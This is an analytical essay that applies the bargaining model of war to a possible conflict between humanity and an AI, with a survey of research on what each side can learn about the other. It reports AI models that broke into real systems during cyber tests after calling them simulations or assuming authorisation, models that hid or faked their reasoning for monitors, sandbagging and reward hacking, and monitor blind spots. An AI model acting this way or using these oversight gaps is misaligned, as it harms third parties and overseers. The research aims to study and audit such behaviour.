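# One-sided information between a transparent humanity and an opaque AI: who concedes, and does the risk of war rise?

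## Why private information can cause war, and what it means for it to be one-sided

In political science, the bargaining model of war treats war as a failed negotiation. Two parties want the same thing and could fight for it, but fighting would harm them both. They would do better to settle on roughly the terms a war would bring. One of the main explanations researchers give for why parties sometimes fail to settle is private information, which is something one party knows about its own strength, its aims or how much a war would harm it that the other does not.

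Political scientists built the model for states, and a few writers have recently applied it to a possible conflict between humanity and a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) with goals of its own. In that conflict, the AI may hold most of the private information. AI systems learn from human writing that describes governments, armies and markets at length, while even the engineers who train such a system understand only part of what goes on inside it. Whether this imbalance makes war more likely, and which side concedes more, depends on how private information hinders a deal.

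### The puzzle of costly war

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) argued that war harms both sides whoever wins, so both would have been better off agreeing to the same result without fighting. He was rejecting a view then common among scholars of war, that two rational states can reach a deadlock in which no settlement suits both of them better than fighting. Explaining a war therefore requires showing what kept the two governments from such a settlement, not only why fighting looked attractive to a government.

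Suppose A and B dispute a prize of size 1, which they can divide in any proportion. If they fight, the winner takes everything. A wins with probability p, and the war costs A an amount a and B an amount b. Each side's expected payoff from war is its chance of winning minus its cost, so A expects p − a and B expects 1 − p − b. If a peaceful division gives A a share x and B the rest, A accepts if x is at least p − a. B accepts if 1 − x is at least 1 − p − b, which means x is at most p + b. Any x between p − a and p + b is therefore at least as good as war for both sides. These values of x form the bargaining range, and its width is a + b, the total cost of the war, unless the limits of 0 or 1 cut it short. A shift in military power changes p, which moves the range up or down but does not close it.

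In Fearon's example, two people are dividing $100. They can also fight over it, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each on average, so both would do better with any split that gives each of them more than $30.

The result holds only if both sides accept that there is some true chance of victory, even if they estimate it differently. They must also not enjoy gambling, and they must be able to divide the prize finely. Fearon thinks this last condition is less of a problem than it looks, because states can link one issue to another or pay each other, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska.

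That leaves him with two main explanations of war between rational parties. One is a commitment problem, in which a good deal exists but one side cannot trust the other to keep it, for instance because the other will be stronger next year and want more. Commitment problems can cause war even between parties that know everything about each other. They may well matter a great deal between humanity and a fast-improving AI, but they are a separate subject. The other explanation is private information, combined with a reason to misrepresent it.

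### A running example

Suppose humanity and an AI dispute a prize of size 1, and a war would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1. The AI may be strong, with a 0.6 probability of winning, or weak, with a 0.4 probability. Game theorists call these possible versions of a party its types.

| | Strong AI | Weak AI |
|---|---|---|
| AI's chance of winning | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| AI's war payoff | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Humanity's war payoff | 0.3 | 0.5 |
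| Bargaining range (the AI's share) | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 to 0.5 |

If humanity knows whether the AI is strong or weak, there is no war. When humanity makes a single final offer, it offers a strong AI 0.5 and a weak AI 0.3, which is what each could expect from fighting, and keeps the rest. (A party that is indifferent between a deal and a war takes the deal.) When the AI makes the final demand, a strong AI takes 0.7 and a weak one 0.5, and humanity accepts because a war would leave it no better off. Making the final proposal is worth 0.2 to either side, the amount that a war would have destroyed.

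Suppose only the AI knows its type, and humanity believes the AI is strong with probability q. The bargaining ranges for the two types overlap only at an even split, so humanity can always secure peace by offering half. But half is 0.2 more than humanity needs to offer a weak AI. If q is low enough, humanity may prefer to offer less and accept some risk of war. Private information can therefore cause war even though there is a deal that both types would accept.

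### Why the informed side cannot simply say so

Humanity could ask the AI which type it is. A strong AI would truthfully answer that it is strong. A weak AI has reason to give the same answer, because it would get 0.5 instead of 0.3 if humanity believed it. Humanity therefore learns nothing from the answer. Fearon proves a general version of this for a game in which one side, whose cost of war is private, can announce anything it likes before the other makes a demand. As long as the demanding side does not pick its demand at random, it makes the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war is the same as if nobody had spoken.

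His historical example is July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia could not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Berlin had already discounted such warnings. Three days earlier, the German foreign secretary had written that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". Such warnings fail to persuade because a state that was bluffing could issue them just as easily. An act such as mobilising an army can persuade if a weaker or less determined party would not dare to copy it, but such acts often carry a risk of war themselves. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues that these failures come from strategic incentives rather than a lack of ability, so general advances in AI may not fix them by default.

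The 1904 war between Japan and Russia is the case in Fearon's paper closest to one-sided information. Russian leaders, like most European observers, thought Russia would almost certainly win. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had an even chance if it attacked at once. Much of this difference came from Japan's private information. Its intelligence service had a clear picture of Russian forces in Northeast Asia, and its leaders knew how much a decade of reform and training had improved their largely untested army. In the 1903 talks, Japan was willing to compromise, but Russia made no real concessions. Japan could not convince the Russians that they were overconfident, because they had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of Japanese troops, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

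Fearon doubts that hidden strength often matters. If it did, leaders who meet a stubborn opponent should sometimes conclude that they are less likely to win than they had thought. He knew of no clear instance of this in any international crisis, although leaders very often revise their view of an opponent's willingness to fight. This is a reason to be cautious about the running example, in which the hidden fact is strength. An AI might differ from a state here, since nobody can count its forces the way they can count a state's divisions, but that would need separate evidence.

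### One-sided and two-sided information

Private information is one-sided when only one of the two parties has any, and two-sided when both do. The running example is one-sided, but it would become two-sided if humanity also had a secret, such as whether its cost of war was 0.1 or 0.2. To call the information between humanity and an AI one-sided is therefore to claim both that the AI knows something about itself that humanity does not and that humanity has nothing important left to hide. The evidence could support one of these claims but not the other.

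It also matters what the secret is about. In *Crisis Bargaining without Mediation*, Leventoğlu (2011) separates private values from common values. Under private values, the hidden fact, such as a party's cost of fighting, affects only its holder's war payoff. If each side had an even chance of winning and the AI's cost were either 0.1 or 0.3, the AI's war payoff would be 0.4 or 0.2, but humanity's would be 0.4 either way. Under common values, the hidden fact affects both sides' war payoffs. The running example has common values, because a strong AI wins more often and humanity less often. If humanity learns the AI's type, it therefore also learns how well it would itself do in a war. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2011) study the case in which both sides have secrets. They conclude that uncertainty about an opponent's costs may be fairly harmless to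 peace talks, while uncertainty about its strength makes peace much harder to guarantee.

Who moves first also matters. If the uninformed side makes the offer, the informed side's answer helps reveal its type, since a weak AI will accept offers that a strong one refuses (screening). If the informed side moves first, its move may reveal its type (signalling). Leventoğlu finds that when one side can dictate the procedure, the cause of war under private values is the same whichever side has the private information. Under common values, the cause depends on which side is informed, because an informed party's demand can change the other party's estimate of its own chances of winning.

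Knowing an opponent's type is different from predicting its choices, and calling humanity "transparent" can easily confuse the two. An AI might know exactly how much a war would harm humanity and still be unable to predict whether humanity would hold firm in a standoff, perhaps because humanity had not yet decided. Or it might predict a cabinet's next move from a long record of similar moves, with only a vague idea of how much a war would harm the country.

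Knowing the other side's type and forecasting its move also have different consequences. A side that knows the other's type knows which deals the other will accept, which affects the terms of a settlement and the danger of a misjudged offer. A forecast of the other side's move helps only a party that has to act before seeing that move. If humanity makes a single final offer, the AI gains nothing by forecasting it, because it will see the offer before it answers. But when two drivers race towards each other and each must decide whether to swerve, a forecast may decide the outcome, and not always in the forecaster's favour, because a driver who is certain that the other will keep straight on has to swerve.

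### Goldstein's argument about AI and humanity

The philosopher Simon Goldstein applied Fearon's model to AI in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) and concluded that information failures are especially likely between AI and humanity. An information failure, in his sense, happens when the two sides disagree so much about who would win that there is no division both prefer to war.

Goldstein argues that an AI's strength is hard to judge, for several reasons. Developers test AI systems on sets of questions or tasks, and there is no obvious way to convert a percentage of right answers into a chance of winning a war. AI systems are also hard to interpret, because their strategies emerge from training rather than being written by a designer, and they often behave in surprising ways under conditions unlike those of their tests. Humans and AI have never fought a war, so there is no record to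 learn from. Such a war might be fought over information and networks more than territory. Biological and chemical weapons may not affect machines, and an AI may make decisions within nanoseconds.

All this might leave both sides equally unsure, in which case they could still agree on the odds. Goldstein responds to this objection that an AI may forecast by methods quite unlike human ones and so reach different predictions. He also expects humans to be overconfident. Many people doubt that AI systems could ever become full agents, and may still think of them as docile servants once they have. These people in effect put humanity's chance of victory at 1. Each side also has a motive to bluff, and bluffing may have a larger effect than usual when people know so little about what AI can do.

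In the running example, if humanity were so overconfident that it felt sure of winning, it would expect 0.9 from a war and would leave the AI at most 0.1, which even a weak AI would refuse. The bargaining range disappears once the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 1.2, which is 1 plus the total cost of war. Beliefs that fit the example never exceed that total. Even if humanity were convinced that it faced a weak AI when the AI was strong, each side would put its own chance at 0.6, and an even split would still just satisfy both. War in the example comes from humanity's gamble on a low offer, which requires much less disagreement than Goldstein's mechanism does.

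Goldstein's replies support the claim that the two sides would disagree about who would win, which is weaker than the claim that one side has private information. If the AI knows its type and humanity does not, their estimates will almost always differ. With q at one half, humanity puts the AI's chance of winning at 0.5, while the AI knows that it is either 0.6 or 0.4. But two parties can also disagree when neither has a secret. When analysts reach different conclusions from the same facts because the world is complicated, Fearon attributes this to bounded rationality, the limited capacity of real reasoners, and not to private information. Goldstein's point about different forecasting methods is an example of bounded rationality, and overconfidence is a bias. Only bluffing requires a secret, and Goldstein expects both sides to bluff.

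One remedy Goldstein proposes is to build AI systems that analyse data in the way humans do. That might help the two sides interpret the same evidence alike, but it wouldn't reveal a fact that only one side knows. He also recommends better tests of AI capabilities and more research into how AI systems work, which could help with both problems.

Some of Goldstein's reasons could still support the stronger claim. The war's novelty makes its outcome hard for anyone to predict, but poor tests and unreadable inner workings make the AI's capabilities hard for humans in particular to judge. If the AI knows those capabilities better than humans do, it has private information. Goldstein says that AI systems aware of their own situation would know what capabilities they had, but he does not argue that an AI would know more about itself than humans know about it, or that humans would have little to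 hide from it. An AI could also be as poor a judge of its own strength as its makers are.

### What the two-party picture assumes

Treating humanity and an AI as two bargainers assumes, among other things, that their goals conflict, since otherwise they would have nothing to divide. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, points out that this requires no view about an AI's inner life. It is enough that AI systems act as if they pursued goals, and that those goals can differ from the ones their developers intended. In Mohseni's account, the alternative to a deal is whatever follows when the two parties stop cooperating, which need not be a shooting war.

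The two sides also need roughly comparable power. Goldstein confines his argument to AI systems about as powerful as humans, because models of strategic conflict don't apply to people who step on ant-hills. If the AI in the running example won with probability 0.95, humanity's war payoff would be below zero, so humanity would accept a deal that gave it nothing. Peace would then be easy to reach but worth very little. Mohseni makes a related point about bargains, that an agreement can be peaceful and acceptable to both sides and still leave the weaker one worse off than if the two had never met. A low risk of war therefore doesn't show that humanity is doing well.

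Finally, the model assumes a unified humanity and a unified AI. When Goldstein posted his paper's introduction on an online forum, one reader thought this unlikely. Goldstein replied that the argument needs only one AI, or several acting together, with enough power to compete strategically with human states. Fearon makes the same simplification for states, and sets aside leaders who benefit from wars that harm their citizens. The simplification matters for information because a company may know things about its own AI system that no government knows, so what "humanity" knows depends on who is bargaining.

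## What an AI system can find out about people and institutions

If humanity is transparent to an AI, it is mainly because people have written so much down. Companies train language models on a large part of the public internet, and many models can search the web while they work. But governments and companies keep secrets, and the people who train a model decide much of what information it gets.

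### What is public and what is secret

Most democracies publish their laws, budgets and parliamentary debates. Armies publish doctrine, which sets out in general terms how they mean to fight, and historians describe how governments behaved in earlier crises. Much of this would help an AI estimate how badly a war would harm humanity. For example, it could learn from public reports how heavily a country relies on its power grid, or how quickly a parliament has approved emergency spending.

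AI companies publish their safety plans, and sometimes the weaknesses of those plans. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that one of its monitoring systems would have flagged only about 1% of a model's actions during a serious incident. The monitor classified the actions as harmless because the model had written that its surroundings were a simulation. Any later model that reads the report can learn this, although Anthropic said it would strengthen the monitor.

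States keep other things secret, such as the locations of their missile submarines, the software flaws their agencies can exploit, and most of their war plans. Companies rarely describe their security in detail, and they may even want an AI to hold false beliefs about it. Lukas Finnveden, who wrote *Being honest with AIs* (Redwood Research, 2025), thinks it reasonable to mislead an AI about the safety measures that constrain it, because an AI that misunderstands those measures will find it harder to get around them.

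Other facts are missing from the record although nobody is hiding them. If a cabinet has not decided whether it would fight, there is no decision for an AI to discover. A model's training data also stop at some date, so the model learns of later events only if it searches for them or someone tells it. As a result, it can misread its surroundings. In one of Anthropic's simulated tests, a model assumed the year was still 2025 and argued that certificates with later dates could not come from the real internet.

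### Predicting what people will choose

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) tests how well a language model can predict individual choices. The researchers gathered 160 psychology experiments in which 60,092 people made more than 10 million choices. In many of the experiments, people chose between gambles or learned by trial and error which option paid best. The researchers rewrote every experiment as text and further trained Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available language model from Meta, on the choices of 90% of the participants. They tested the resulting model, Centaur, on the remaining 10%.

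Centaur predicted these new participants' choices better than the original Llama did. It also beat the specialised models that psychologists had built for particular tasks in all but one experiment. It assigned an average probability of about 64% to the choices people made, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. (These are geometric means, converted from the reported log-likelihoods.) It could also predict people's choices in a familiar game with a new cover story and in logic problems, which the researchers had kept out of its training data. In a study of four economic games, it predicted people's moves with 64% accuracy but an artificial agent's with only 35%, which suggests that it had learned something specific to humans.

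Critics doubt that Centaur understands the tasks. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, deleted the instructions from four tasks that it predicts especially well. A model that relied on the instructions should have dropped to chance. Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four, even with false instructions to always answer "J". Given only the sequence of choices, it still beat them on two of the four, although it did better with the original text. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* attributes much of its advantage to patterns in the order of people's choices. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) found that a specialised model outdid Centaur on a card-sorting task outside Centaur's training data.

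These criticisms matter more for psychology than for bargaining, because an opponent can use a correct prediction of a person's next move even if it is based only on habit. But habits can be learned only from a record of earlier choices, and no such record exists for a first conflict between humans and an AI.

Another way to predict someone is to give a model detailed information about that person. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used each transcript to predict that person's answers to survey questions. The original 2024 version became known for finding that the simulations matched people's answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers two weeks later.

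The researchers have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent model. Always guessing the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and adding only a person's demographic details raised this to just 60.4%. With the interview and the person's answers to other survey questions, the model reached 72.8%. Participants repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time when asked again, so the model came fairly close to the practical limit on questions of attitude.

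It did much worse on behaviour that resembles bargaining. The same people played games for real money, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. The interviews and surveys did not help here. The average error was 0.29 with them and 0.27 with demographic details alone, while people's own repeated choices differed by 0.21. The simulated people also stayed too close to the choice that earned the most money. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) and *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) also found that simulated people were too rational. In the first study, their answers correlated with those of the real people at only 0.20 on average.

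An AI that made this mistake could misjudge what humans will accept. In the running example, it would expect humanity to settle for 0.3 against a strong AI, because humanity could expect no more from a war. But people might refuse so small a share out of anger.

Some of the weakness may come from the way companies turn language models into assistants. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and train it to give answers that people approve of. Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, compared 120 base models with their approval-trained versions on 10,050 decisions people made in bargaining, price negotiation, persuasion and repeated games. The base model tracked people's decisions more closely in 213 comparisons, and the approval-trained version did so in 22. In the bargaining game, where two players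 take turns proposing how to split a sum that shrinks over time, the base model was closer in 75 comparisons and the approval-trained version in 4.

The approval-trained versions predicted better in games played only once and in the first round of longer games. Shapira and colleagues conclude that this training shifts a model's predictions towards how people think they should behave, which helps until players start to reward and punish each other for earlier moves. These counts only compare the models and don't measure how accurate either was, but they suggest that an AI could predict more about a long negotiation than the chatbots people use can.

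### Finding the person behind a pseudonym

People write a great deal online under invented names. Most of them used to be safe because identifying someone took a skilled investigator hours. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026) tested whether AI changes this. They collected 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their profiles to their real identities on LinkedIn. They removed names, links and usernames, and gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had posted. Searching the web on its own, the agent named the right person in 226 cases (67%) and a wrong one in 25. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

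In a larger test, the researchers tried to match 987 LinkedIn profiles to the right accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. When set strictly enough that 99% of its guesses were correct, their method found 45% of the matches. An older technique, which compares lists of attributes such as cities and employers, found 0.1%. The researchers also ran the agent on interviews with scientists that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. It appears to have identified 9 of the 33 scientists who had talked about their past research, though the researchers could check these matches only by hand.

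People who link a forum account to their real name have probably taken less care than people with something to hide, so the success rate on truly anonymous accounts is likely lower. The rate also depends on how much someone writes. In a test on Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the method identified 3% of those who had mentioned only one film in both places and 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more.

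An AI could use such methods to learn what officials or engineers say when they think they are anonymous. Lermen and colleagues warn that hostile groups could identify important decision-makers and befriend them online. But these methods only connect things that people have already published, so they cannot uncover a plan that nobody has posted.

### Telling a test from real use

The experiments so far gave the models true information about people, but developers often put a model in an invented situation to see how it behaves. Such tests would put a model at little disadvantage if it could always recognise them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from tests and which from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect.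 Human judges scored 0.92.

The models in that study judged records of other conversations. Anthropic's 2026 report covers four incidents in which Claude models had to judge their own surroundings and broke into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model had to find hidden information on a target in the exercise. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access. The runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours, so the models saw a great deal of evidence about where they were.

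Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When it found real web domains, it concluded that "this is a very elaborate simulated-internet environment". When security companies' scanners installed a package it had uploaded, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence separately to fresh copies of the same model, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions.

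The model could read the evidence that its actions might affect real systems, but in the middle of its task it mostly explained that evidence away. Anthropic replayed the run, pausing at many points to ask the model whether its actions might have such effects. Shortly after committing to its plan, the model answered yes in up to 88% of replies, but by the middle of the run it almost never did.

Stronger evidence that the setting was real changed what the model wrote more than what it did. Anthropic replayed the run from just before the model committed to the plan, with the record edited to make the setting look more real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead with the plan in roughly 45% of replays with or without the edits. It abandoned the plan only when the record explicitly stated that the machine was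 live on the public internet.

An unreleased research model of similar ability did try to find out where it was. After its target shut down, it ran many checks and decided that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. Fresh copies of the model judged 66% of the evidence from this period to be real, compared with 31% for the original model during the incident. The model later recognised the name of a real company and stopped its attack, but this may have been luck, because when Anthropic replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

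During an exercise involving an invented company, Claude Opus 4.7 found and targeted a real company with almost the same name. It understood that the company was real but misjudged what it had permission to do. When Anthropic asked whether it was authorised to enter the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time, and it tended to assume that the company had an arrangement with the organisers. Further proof that the company was real did not change its behaviour. A notice forbidding access reduced the share of replays in which it touched the system from about 69% to 23%.

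An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 never called its surroundings a simulation. It accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried eight times to abandon the task, but another configuration error stopped it. It then mistook a stranger's computer for part of the exercise.

Anthropic at first said that the models attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It now thinks their reasoning was biased towards conclusions that let them continue, and it has some doubt that Mythos 5's stated belief was entirely genuine. If the belief wasn't genuine, that incident is weaker evidence about whether models can recognise reality and stronger evidence about whether they act on what they recognise. Anthropic also points to its own training as a cause, since many of its training environments are simulations and a model that is unsure may lean towards concluding that it is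 in another one.

An AI system that concludes its situation is fake is often correct. When Anthropic rebuilt the situation as a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and in all of these it correctly regarded either the whole setting or the people in it as fake. Newer models are better at recognizing that the systems in the original incidents were real. Anthropic showed several models the records of Mythos 5 and the research model up to just before a harmful step. Claude Mythos 5.1 acknowledged that the systems were real about 65% of the time for one record and 79% for the other, while Mythos 5 did so at most 22% of the time.

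### Why an AI may distrust a sincere offer

The same uncertainty affects any deal that humans might propose, because the AI has to believe the offer for the deal to work. *Making deals with early schemers* (2025), by Julian Stastny and two co-authors, argues that developers might pay an AI whose goals conflict with theirs to reveal those goals and cooperate. Buck Shlegeris, one of the co-authors, explains in *Linkpost* (2025) that an AI strong enough to take over would probably refuse, but a weaker one might have no better option.

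An AI has good reasons to doubt offers from humans. Finnveden points out that humans control much of what an AI remembers and perceives, and that they already test AI systems on many made-up scenarios. An AI offered payment for evidence of its real goals could suspect an experiment in which it would give up the evidence and never see the payment. No law protects it from fraud, and Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) adds that an AI often cannot tell whether it is dealing with its developer or with a customer pretending to be the developer.

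Even an AI that is good at spotting tests may be unable to identify sincere offers reliably if they are rare. Suppose one offer in a hundred is sincere, and an AI classifies both sincere and fake offers correctly nine times out of ten. An offer that looks sincere to the AI then has only about an 8% chance of being sincere, because the fakes that pass as sincere outnumber the sincere offers it recognises by eleven to one.

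Doubt about whether an offer is sincere can prevent a deal even when both sides know exactly who would win a war. In the running example, a strong AI expects 0.5 from fighting. Suppose it would get nothing if it accepted a false offer. If it thinks an offer has an 80% chance of being sincere, a share of 0.5 is worth only 0.4 to it, so it will accept no less than 0.625. Humanity would rather fight than offer more than 0.7. If the AI's confidence falls below about 71%, there is no offer that both sides prefer to war, even if humanity is sincere.

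This calculation assumes that accepting a false offer leaves the AI worse off. If the AI reveals its goals in a test, its developers may withdraw it from use. If tests had no consequences, the AI could answer every offer as if it were real.

Finnveden suggests three remedies. Companies could stop running fake versions of deals they might later want to offer. They could choose a string of text and never lie to an AI when that string is present. They could also promise to compensate an AI later for any harm it suffers by helping them, especially if they had deceived it. The first remedy would make it harder to learn how an AI behaves, since made-up scenarios are one of the main ways of doing so.

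Forethought's draft turns these ideas into rules for a company. The company would mark trustworthy statements with special tags, block customers from using the tags, and log every use. But the AI also learns about the policy from material its developer has selected, and might suspect that the policy itself is part of an experiment. Forethought proposes adopting the policy early to build up a public record, and including internal discussions of it in the training data. It hopes that advanced models will be able to tell such a record from a forgery, but the proposal is a rough research note and nobody has shown that this would work. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* recommends favouring deals that both sides can complete soon and verify, which would avoid part of the problem by relying less on long-term promises.

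### Which human secrets would matter in a conflict

Humanity's likely losses are probably the easiest factor in a war payoff for an AI to estimate, because they depend on economies and infrastructure that people describe in detail. The chance of victory is harder to estimate because it depends partly on classified forces and on security measures that developers have reason to hide or misrepresent. This is private information with common values, meaning that it affects both sides' payoffs. An AI could know its own capabilities perfectly and still not know its war payoff if it couldn't tell whether a hidden monitor would catch its first move.

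Humanity's intentions are also partly private. An AI can read about how governments behaved in past crises and predict many routine choices, but current models are poor at predicting how individuals act when money is at stake, and they cannot reliably check whether an offer is sincere. The running example assumes that humanity has no secrets, so it overstates how transparent humans are.

The assumption that humanity is transparent overstates what an AI can find out, and the size of the overstatement depends on where the AI is. A model working inside a company may read plans and messages that no outsider sees, but a model under test sees mainly what the testers choose to show it, and the testers know which parts are false.

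## What people can find out about an AI system

A company that trains a language model can read every number in it. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B consists of about 70 billion numbers, called parameters, which anyone can download. Whoever runs the model can also record its activations, the further numbers it calculates when it processes a text. Yet researchers whose job is to explain such models write on Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally".

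Training adjusts a model's numbers little by little until its output improves, and nobody decides what any one of them is for. A developer can run the model on a given text to see how it responds, but cannot run it on every text it might receive. To know how it would respond to the rest, the developer has to work out what the numbers do in combination.

An AI's goals, its capabilities and its likely behaviour in a new situation can each be unclear, and they matter to bargaining in different ways. Capabilities affect both sides' payoffs from war, goals may affect only the AI's payoff, and behaviour is something people have to forecast.

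### Searching for a hidden goal

In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues tested whether people can discover an AI's goals by planting one and having investigators look for it. They trained a model to exploit flaws in the scoring of its answers, which researchers call reward hacking, and then trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams examined the model without knowing the objective, and three found it (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026).

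A chat model normally writes only the assistant's side of a conversation. Marks and colleagues used techniques that make it write the user's side instead, or continue a plain piece of text outside any conversation. The text it produces this way may reveal things it has learned to hide as an assistant.

Three teams out of four is an encouraging result, but it comes from a single model, and the teams could not repeat the exercise once they knew the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human teams with an AI investigator. Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. Some models learned their behaviour from sample conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, some with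 a weaker method and others with a stronger one.

The investigator, a small Claude model, questioned each model and then made ten guesses, succeeding if any of them was right. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat alone and 58% with the best tool, which had a second AI write many varied openings for the model to continue. Tools that look inside the model helped less. They raised the success rate from about 40% to 47% on the models that were easiest to audit, but on average lowered it slightly on the models with the stronger training against confessing.

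How a model was trained mattered as much as the tools. Averaged over all the tools, the investigator succeeded 51% of the time with models that learned their secret from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22% of the time with models that learned their secret from sample conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which of these models a future AI with its own goals would resemble.

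In some cases the investigator had the evidence but misread it. One model became more excitable as a conversation went on, and the investigator had summaries describing this, but it concluded that the model was a flatterer. A more capable investigator might do better. But the researchers had planted each behaviour with a short, narrow course of training, which may leave clearer traces than a goal that develops gradually.

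### Measuring what an AI can do

An AI might also perform worse on a test than it could, which researchers call sandbagging. Whether a capable AI gains by looking weak depends on how humanity would respond, which the bargaining models address. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging. One group prepared five AI models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the question contained a password. The other three were honest, but the group could give any of the five odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

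The auditors had 160 hours to identify which of five models were sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. They classified one model correctly, missing one of the two sandbagging models and wrongly flagging all three honest ones. With another 80 hours and permission to train the models, they classified two correctly, which is still fewer than random guessing would get on average.

Training recovered hidden ability much better than it showed which models had hidden it. Training on a single worked answer to a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. This uncertainty matters less to humanity as a bargainer than it would to an auditor, because a bargainer mainly needs to know how strong the AI is, whether or not it was hiding its strength.

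The method recovered the hidden ability only when the worked answer came from the same test; training on other tasks did not recover it. A stronger model supplied the answers in the experiment, but nobody can write the worked answer for something that no person or trusted model can do. Another limit is that the tests had clear right answers. Goldstein's objection that a test score does not convert into a chance of winning a war applies to them too.

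In the running example, a test would change q, humanity's belief that the AI is strong. Suppose a test exposes 60% of strong AIs that pose as weak and never accuses a weak AI. If q starts at 0.5 and the test finds nothing, q falls to about 0.29, which still leaves plenty of doubt. The auditors' first attempt was no better than a test that accuses weak and strong AIs equally often, which would leave q at 0.5.

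High scores are usually harder to fake than low ones, because an AI cannot solve a problem that is beyond it. A high score therefore sets a minimum for the AI's ability, unless the AI cheated.

### What written reasoning leaves out

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer or act, and developers use other AI systems to scan this text for signs of trouble. How much this helps depends on how faithfully the text reflects what drives the model's behavior.

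*How to train your model organism* (2026) measured how far audits depend on models disclosing their biases in their written reasoning. The researchers planted biases about race, gender or age in clinical models and had an AI auditor search for them. They also counted how often each model's reasoning mentioned the bias when the model acted on it. In audits that relied only on the model's text, the auditor mostly found the biases that the reasoning mentioned. The correlation between audit success and this count was 0.79, where 1 would be a perfect match.

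Models sometimes leave important things out of their written reasoning. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, its researchers found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not write this down. Someone reading only its reasoning would have taken its good behaviour as a sign of how it behaves in real use.

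Newer models also need to write out less of their reasoning. According to Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of its older GPT-5.6 Sol. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cites unnamed sources who say the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning entirely or written a "cover story" for the people monitoring them. Mills gives no figures for how often this happens, so the published comparisons between models are firmer evidence that written reasoning is becoming less informative.

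### Reading the activity inside

Reading a model's activations directly would avoid relying on what it writes. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to break models down into understandable parts and explain how those parts work together. Lindsey's update of December 2026 announces a shift towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

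Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed one such translation method, which uses two copies of the model under study. The first turns a set of activations into a written description. The second receives only that description and tries to reconstruct the activations. The researchers train the two copies together. Descriptions that leave out too much lead to worse reconstructions, so training makes the descriptions more informative. They used this method to discover that Claude Opus 4.6 had recognised tests without saying so.

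This training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked their main findings by other methods. Anthropic already uses tools of this kind in its monitoring, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

A simpler approach is to look for a single signal. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking, and detectors that pick it up while a model is working. Taylor and colleagues had mixed results with deception detectors, which correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models, but the honest models' odd habits set off false alarms.

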